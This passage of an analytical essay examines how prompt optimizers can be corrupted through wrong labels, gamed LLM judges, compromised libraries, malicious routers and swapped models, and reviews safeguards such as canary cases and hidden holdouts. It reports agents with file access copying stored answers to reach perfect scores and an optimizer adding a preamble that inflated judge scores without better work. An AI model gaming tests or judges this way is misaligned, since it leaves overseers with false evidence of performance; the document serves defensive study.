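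One agreement lacked tax clauses that its jurisdiction required, but the program labeled it compliant. The agent correctly reported the missing clauses. The judge followed the label and counted the report as a false alarm, so the optimizer treated a correct answer as an error to fix. It then removed the tax-compliance rules from the agent's prompt, and the score rose even though the agent had become worse at its job.

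Koh and colleagues' deliberate attack on SkillOpt also made correct answers look like failures, but it added a rule, whereas this bug removed rules. A missing rule is harder to find in the finished prompt. A reviewer would have to compare the new prompt with the old one and ask why the tax rules were gone.

The vocabulary case, in which the optimizer added the rigid preamble mentioned earlier, did not depend on wrong labels. The judge decided whether the agent's explanation of a problem matched the human reviewer's. With the preamble, the share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent's precision in finding defects did not change.

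These percentages probably come from very few cases, because the sets on which Wahi scored explanations had at most 19 cases each. At that size, 23.1% must be 3 out of 13, and 80.0% must be 4 out of 5, 8 out of 10 or 12 out of 15. If both figures come from the same set, the number of explanations scored must have changed between the two measurements. The size of the jump is therefore uncertain.

Neither case was an attack. Wahi's own software reversed the tax labels, and nobody had tampered with the judge that favored certain terms. But an attacker could exploit the same weaknesses. For example, someone who could delete the piece of metadata could reverse a label without editing the label itself.

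### Wahi's safeguards

Wahi responded by dividing the work among several components. One model diagnoses failures, another proposes edits and a third reviews them, but none can change the prompt. A separate coordinating agent runs the tests and applies the edits that pass every check. Three of the safeguards could also work in other optimizers.

Wahi uses the term "canary" for a test case that no run should pass without cheating. He discovered the idea by accident. In early runs, agents with file access scored 47 out of 47 on a set of contracts. They also passed the case about the period, whose expected answer no sensible reading of the contract could produce, and this showed that they had copied the stored answers. Without access to the files or the stored answers, the same agent scored 68.1%. Across six sets, every run that copied answers scored 100%, while clean runs scored between 35.3%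 and 88.9%. Wahi now recommends planting an impossible case in each set, so that a perfect score triggers an investigation.

A canary can detect copying by any route, including ones the developer hasn't thought of, but it can't detect a metric that slightly favors the wrong answers. If the bicycle shop's metric gave a small bonus for mentioning the warranty, the chatbot would still fail the impossible case. Because a canary is a deliberately wrong reference answer, the developer should keep it away from the optimizer model.

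The hidden holdout is a set of cases that the models proposing and reviewing edits never receive. Wahi splits the data once, before optimization starts, and reports only the overall pass rate on the hidden part. On the largest set, optimization raised the pass rate by 11.1 percentage points on the 81 training cases and by 10.5 points, or two cases, on the 19 hidden ones. Wahi considers this his only good evidence that an improvement carried over to new cases.

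Seven of the ten sets had no holdout because they had fewer than 20 cases. These seven include every set on which the vocabulary trick could have worked. Even a holdout might not have revealed the trick, because the same judge would have scored the hidden cases. A holdout is better at detecting a prompt that has memorized its training cases.

The mechanical checks run before the reviewing model reads an edit, and that model can't overrule them. They reject edits that add more than one example or break the prompt's required output format, and they normally reject edits that change more than two instructions. They always reject edits that tell the agent to read files or run commands. If an edit passes these checks and the review, the coordinating agent applies it, reruns the training cases, and reverses the edit if the pass rate falls.

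This last rule accepts ties, so a backdoor that doesn't affect the score could pass it. The review might stop the backdoor, but Wahi warns that the reviewing model is an LLM judge with the same faults as any other.

### Did the safeguards work?

Over about 50 rounds of optimization, Wahi logged 13 rejections or reversals:

| Reason | Number |
|---|---|
| The pass rate fell after the edit | 6 |
| The edit told the agent to read files or run commands | 3 |
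| The edit added too many examples | 2 |
| The edit replaced the rubric with a placeholder | 1 |
| A run passed the impossible case | 1 |

Wahi describes each of these as a bad change that the safeguards prevented, which overstates the evidence. Elsewhere, he says the gate accepted the placeholder and only a human audit caught it. At least some of the rejections for too many examples happened because the optimizer's instructions allowed three examples while the check allowed one.

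The six reversals prevented real damage. The reviewing model had approved one of the reversed edits, which then cut a pass rate from 88.9% to 33.3%. But most optimizers with a validation gate would have rejected that edit too. The reversals also depended on an uncorrupted score.

The best evidence for the more unusual safeguards is therefore the three edits about files and commands and the one impossible case. The paper doesn't compare the optimizer with and without these safeguards, and on the largest set no safeguard was triggered. They seem sensible and seem to add little overhead, but four events can't show how well they would work against an attacker who knew about them.

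### Prompt optimization at Dropbox and Nubank

Scoring uses nearly all the tokens in prompt optimization. In Wahi's largest run, the tests used about 45 million tokens, while proposing and reviewing the edit used about 15,000. This gives developers a strong reason to look for a cheaper judge.

*How we optimized Dash's relevance judge with DSPy* (Wang and Meyerzon, 2026) describes a judge that rates from 1 to 5 how relevant a document is to a search in Dash, Dropbox's search product. The best version used OpenAI's o3, which was too expensive to run on everything, so Dropbox used GEPA to rewrite the judge's prompt for a cheaper model, gpt-oss-120b. The new prompt's average squared error against human ratings was 45% lower than the handwritten prompt's. Switching to the cheaper model also let Dropbox label 10 to 100 times as much data for the same money.

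The human raters give a reason with each rating, and GEPA receives those reasons as textual feedback. A dishonest rater could therefore supply both a false score and a convincing argument for it. In early experiments, the optimizer copied usernames, keywords and whole phrases from the documents into the judge's prompt, so any text an attacker had planted in those documents could have become part of the judge's instructions. Dropbox told the optimizer not to copy from examples, and said that the raters worked only with internal documents, which makes planting text harder.

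Dropbox was more careful with the o3 judge, because several systems already relied on it. The optimizer could only choose from a list of one-line rules based on the raters' explanations. An attacker who corrupted the scores could influence which rules it picked but couldn't make it write a new one. Dropbox also counts an unreadable reply as completely wrong, which avoids the fault that let Wahi's empty rubric win.

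Nubank, a financial company with more than 100 million customers, uses GEPA to optimize the prompts of its judges, but has subject experts revise the prompts of the agents that talk to customers (Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026, *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale*). The judges score each new version of an agent's prompt on real or simulated conversations. If the scores hold steady or improve, Nubank tries the new version on some customers and compares its results with the old version's.

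For questions about card delivery, customer satisfaction rose by 37 percentage points compared with earlier agents, and the share of problems solved without a human rose by 29 points. Testing on customers is a useful check on the judges, because an attacker who corrupted the judges would not control what customers thought of the service. It would probably catch a prompt that made the agent rude or unhelpful, but it could miss a backdoor with a rare trigger. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that an agent can also raise customer satisfaction by passing difficult cases to human staff.

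### Who supplies the labels and who reviews the prompt

Software companies sell similar tools. Evidently AI offers an optimizer for judge prompts. The customer labels some examples and can add comments. The optimizer scores each candidate prompt on how often a judge using it agrees with those labels, then returns the final prompt to the customer. Snowflake has optimized judge prompts using results on public benchmarks, whose labels came from outside the company. Koh and colleagues assumed an attacker who contributes to this kind of shared dataset, although nobody has reported tampering with the benchmarks Snowflake used.

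| System | Prompt being optimized | Who supplies the labels | What happens to a new prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wahi's | Agents and judges | Contract reviewers for documents; engineers and a model for code | For agents: mechanical checks, review by a model, new test run |
| Dropbox | Judge | Human raters | Comparison with human ratings |
| Nubank | Judges | Human raters | The judges then score agent prompts before a test on customers |
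| Evidently AI | Judge | The customer | The customer receives it for review |

At Dropbox, Nubank and Evidently AI, the optimizer rewrites a judge's instructions. Corrupted labels would therefore affect customers only through the systems that rely on the judge. At Dropbox, these include search ranking, training data for other models and offline tests.

Human raters have a lot of influence in all these systems, but the published accounts discuss whether raters agree more than whether one might be dishonest. Nubank requires a minimum level of agreement before it trusts a judge, which should help if honest raters outnumber dishonest ones. Review of new prompts is less consistent. Wang and Meyerzon describe how they measured new prompts but do not mention anyone who had to approve them. The AWS, Google Cloud and OpenAI optimizers leave much of the choice of labels and metrics to the customer,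 who also has to notice any problems with them.

### Compromised software and data vendors

An optimizer also depends on software and services that its developer doesn't control. LiteLLM is a popular open-source library that connects applications to AI models. On March 24, 2026, an attacker uploaded two malicious versions of it to PyPI, the public site from which developers install Python software. They were available for about 40 minutes according to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), or at least two hours according to Sonatype's *Compromised litellm PyPI Package Delivers Multi-Stage Credential Stealer*.

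The malicious code could have reached prompt optimizers through DSPy, a framework that depends on LiteLLM and that Dropbox used to run GEPA. The company behind Prodigy, a data-labeling tool with plug-ins that use DSPy, warned customers to check their systems, though its logs showed no downloads of the plug-ins during the attack. The code stole passwords and access keys and could install further malware. It could in principle have changed scores on a developer's machine, but there are no reports that it changed any scores or labels.

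The attack also affected Mercor, which recruits experts to produce training data for companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Nolan (2026), in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*, reports that Mercor confirmed a breach and that a criminal group claimed to have taken up to four terabytes of data. Meta suspended its work with Mercor, according to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026). The reported harm was stolen data, and the OECD's incident record, *Supply Chain Attack on LiteLLM Exposes AI Data, Disrupts Industry Partnerships* (2026), also describes it as exposure of data. Nobody has reported altered labels, although a company like Mercor would be an attractive target for someone who wanted to corrupt them.

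Companies that run models for other businesses have also been breached. *Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026) describes how an attacker used Fireworks AI's credentials to reach data belonging to Uber, Cursor and Notion. At Cursor, the attacker found passwords or keys in stored records of coding agents' work, which led to a tampered extension in Cursor's marketplace. Attackers who get into a company that runs models may therefore change things as well as steal them, though there is no report of changed scores or labels in this case.

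Other attackers collected prompts. *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports thefts from three companies that ran models for customers of OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. *Researchers fed AI 2 million secrets. Strangers used them* (BagheeraAltered, 2026) describes a test for such leaks by the security company Dragos, which sent AI services about two million prompts containing planted web addresses and credentials. Outsiders visited the addresses and used the credentials. Neither report involves altered scores or labels, but stolen prompts could help an attacker prepare, because a request to an LLM judge usually contains the rubric and the answer being scored.

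### Services that change or replace a model's answers

A router is a service that passes requests to models from several companies. Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Is Mine*, tested 28 paid routers and 400 free ones. One paid router and eight free ones inserted malicious code into the models' responses. Two routers did so only under certain conditions, so a quick test could have missed them. In another 17 cases, routers touched Amazon credentials that the researchers had planted.

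Help Net Security's *Command integrity breaks in the LLM routing layer* explains that the altered responses were tool calls, the commands an agent sends to a computer. The published findings do not include altered scores, but a router can read and rewrite everything that passes through it, so it could also change a judge's score from 0.4 to 0.9. No model provider gives customers a cryptographic way to check that a response arrived unchanged. A false score might be harder to detect than an altered command, since it looks like any other score. The study's routers came from online storefronts and public communities, so its figures shouldn't be applied to established cloud companies.

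A service can also corrupt a judge by running a different model from the one requested. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, studied unofficial services that claim to resell access to well-known models. They found that 187 research papers had used 17 such services, and they tested three of the services closely. Of 24 model connections, 11 failed a test that identifies models from their answers, and three more gave noticeably different answers from the official model. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 83.82% of medical exam questions correctly through Google and about 37% through the unofficial services.

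This is the closest documented case to a changed score. If a developer ran a judge through such a service, another model might produce the scores, and the developer would still receive numbers in the usual format. The study did not test judges inside an optimizer, so it does not show that anyone's optimization went wrong. It also did not establish that the operators intended to deceive their customers. Cheap or unreliable service could explain some of the differences.

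*API-TAIL* (2026) describes a way to detect such swaps from the returned text alone, even when a service swaps the model for only some requests. The method wrongly flagged honest services at most 6.9% of the time. When one in ten responses came from another model, it detected the swap at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 tests. It compares the responses with ones the developer generates from a local copy of the claimed model, so it suits open models better than those available only through a company's service. A judge that returns only a number would also provide very little text to examine, so the developer would probably have to send some ordinary questions as well.

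### Has anyone attacked a real optimizer?

No attack on a prompt optimizer's feedback appears to have been documented outside research. In the incidents above, attackers stole data, inserted malicious commands and tampered with software, but there are no reports that they changed a score, critique or label to influence a prompt. The failures in Wahi's report did change prompts, but they were accidents.

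Attackers may have had better options. A stolen password is useful immediately, while a corrupted score helps them only if the optimizer turns it into an instruction they can use and the developer deploys it. Prompt optimization services are also fairly new.

But the lack of reports is weak evidence that no attacks have happened, because a successful attack could easily look like a poor metric or a bad label. Wahi found his empty rubric through a human audit and the copied answers through a badly written test case. A company without that audit or test case might never have noticed. Stolen credentials, by contrast, leave a trace when someone uses them, which is how Dragos and the router study detected theft. Researchers could run a similar test for scores by sending answers with known scores through commercial routers and checking whether the scores come back unchanged.
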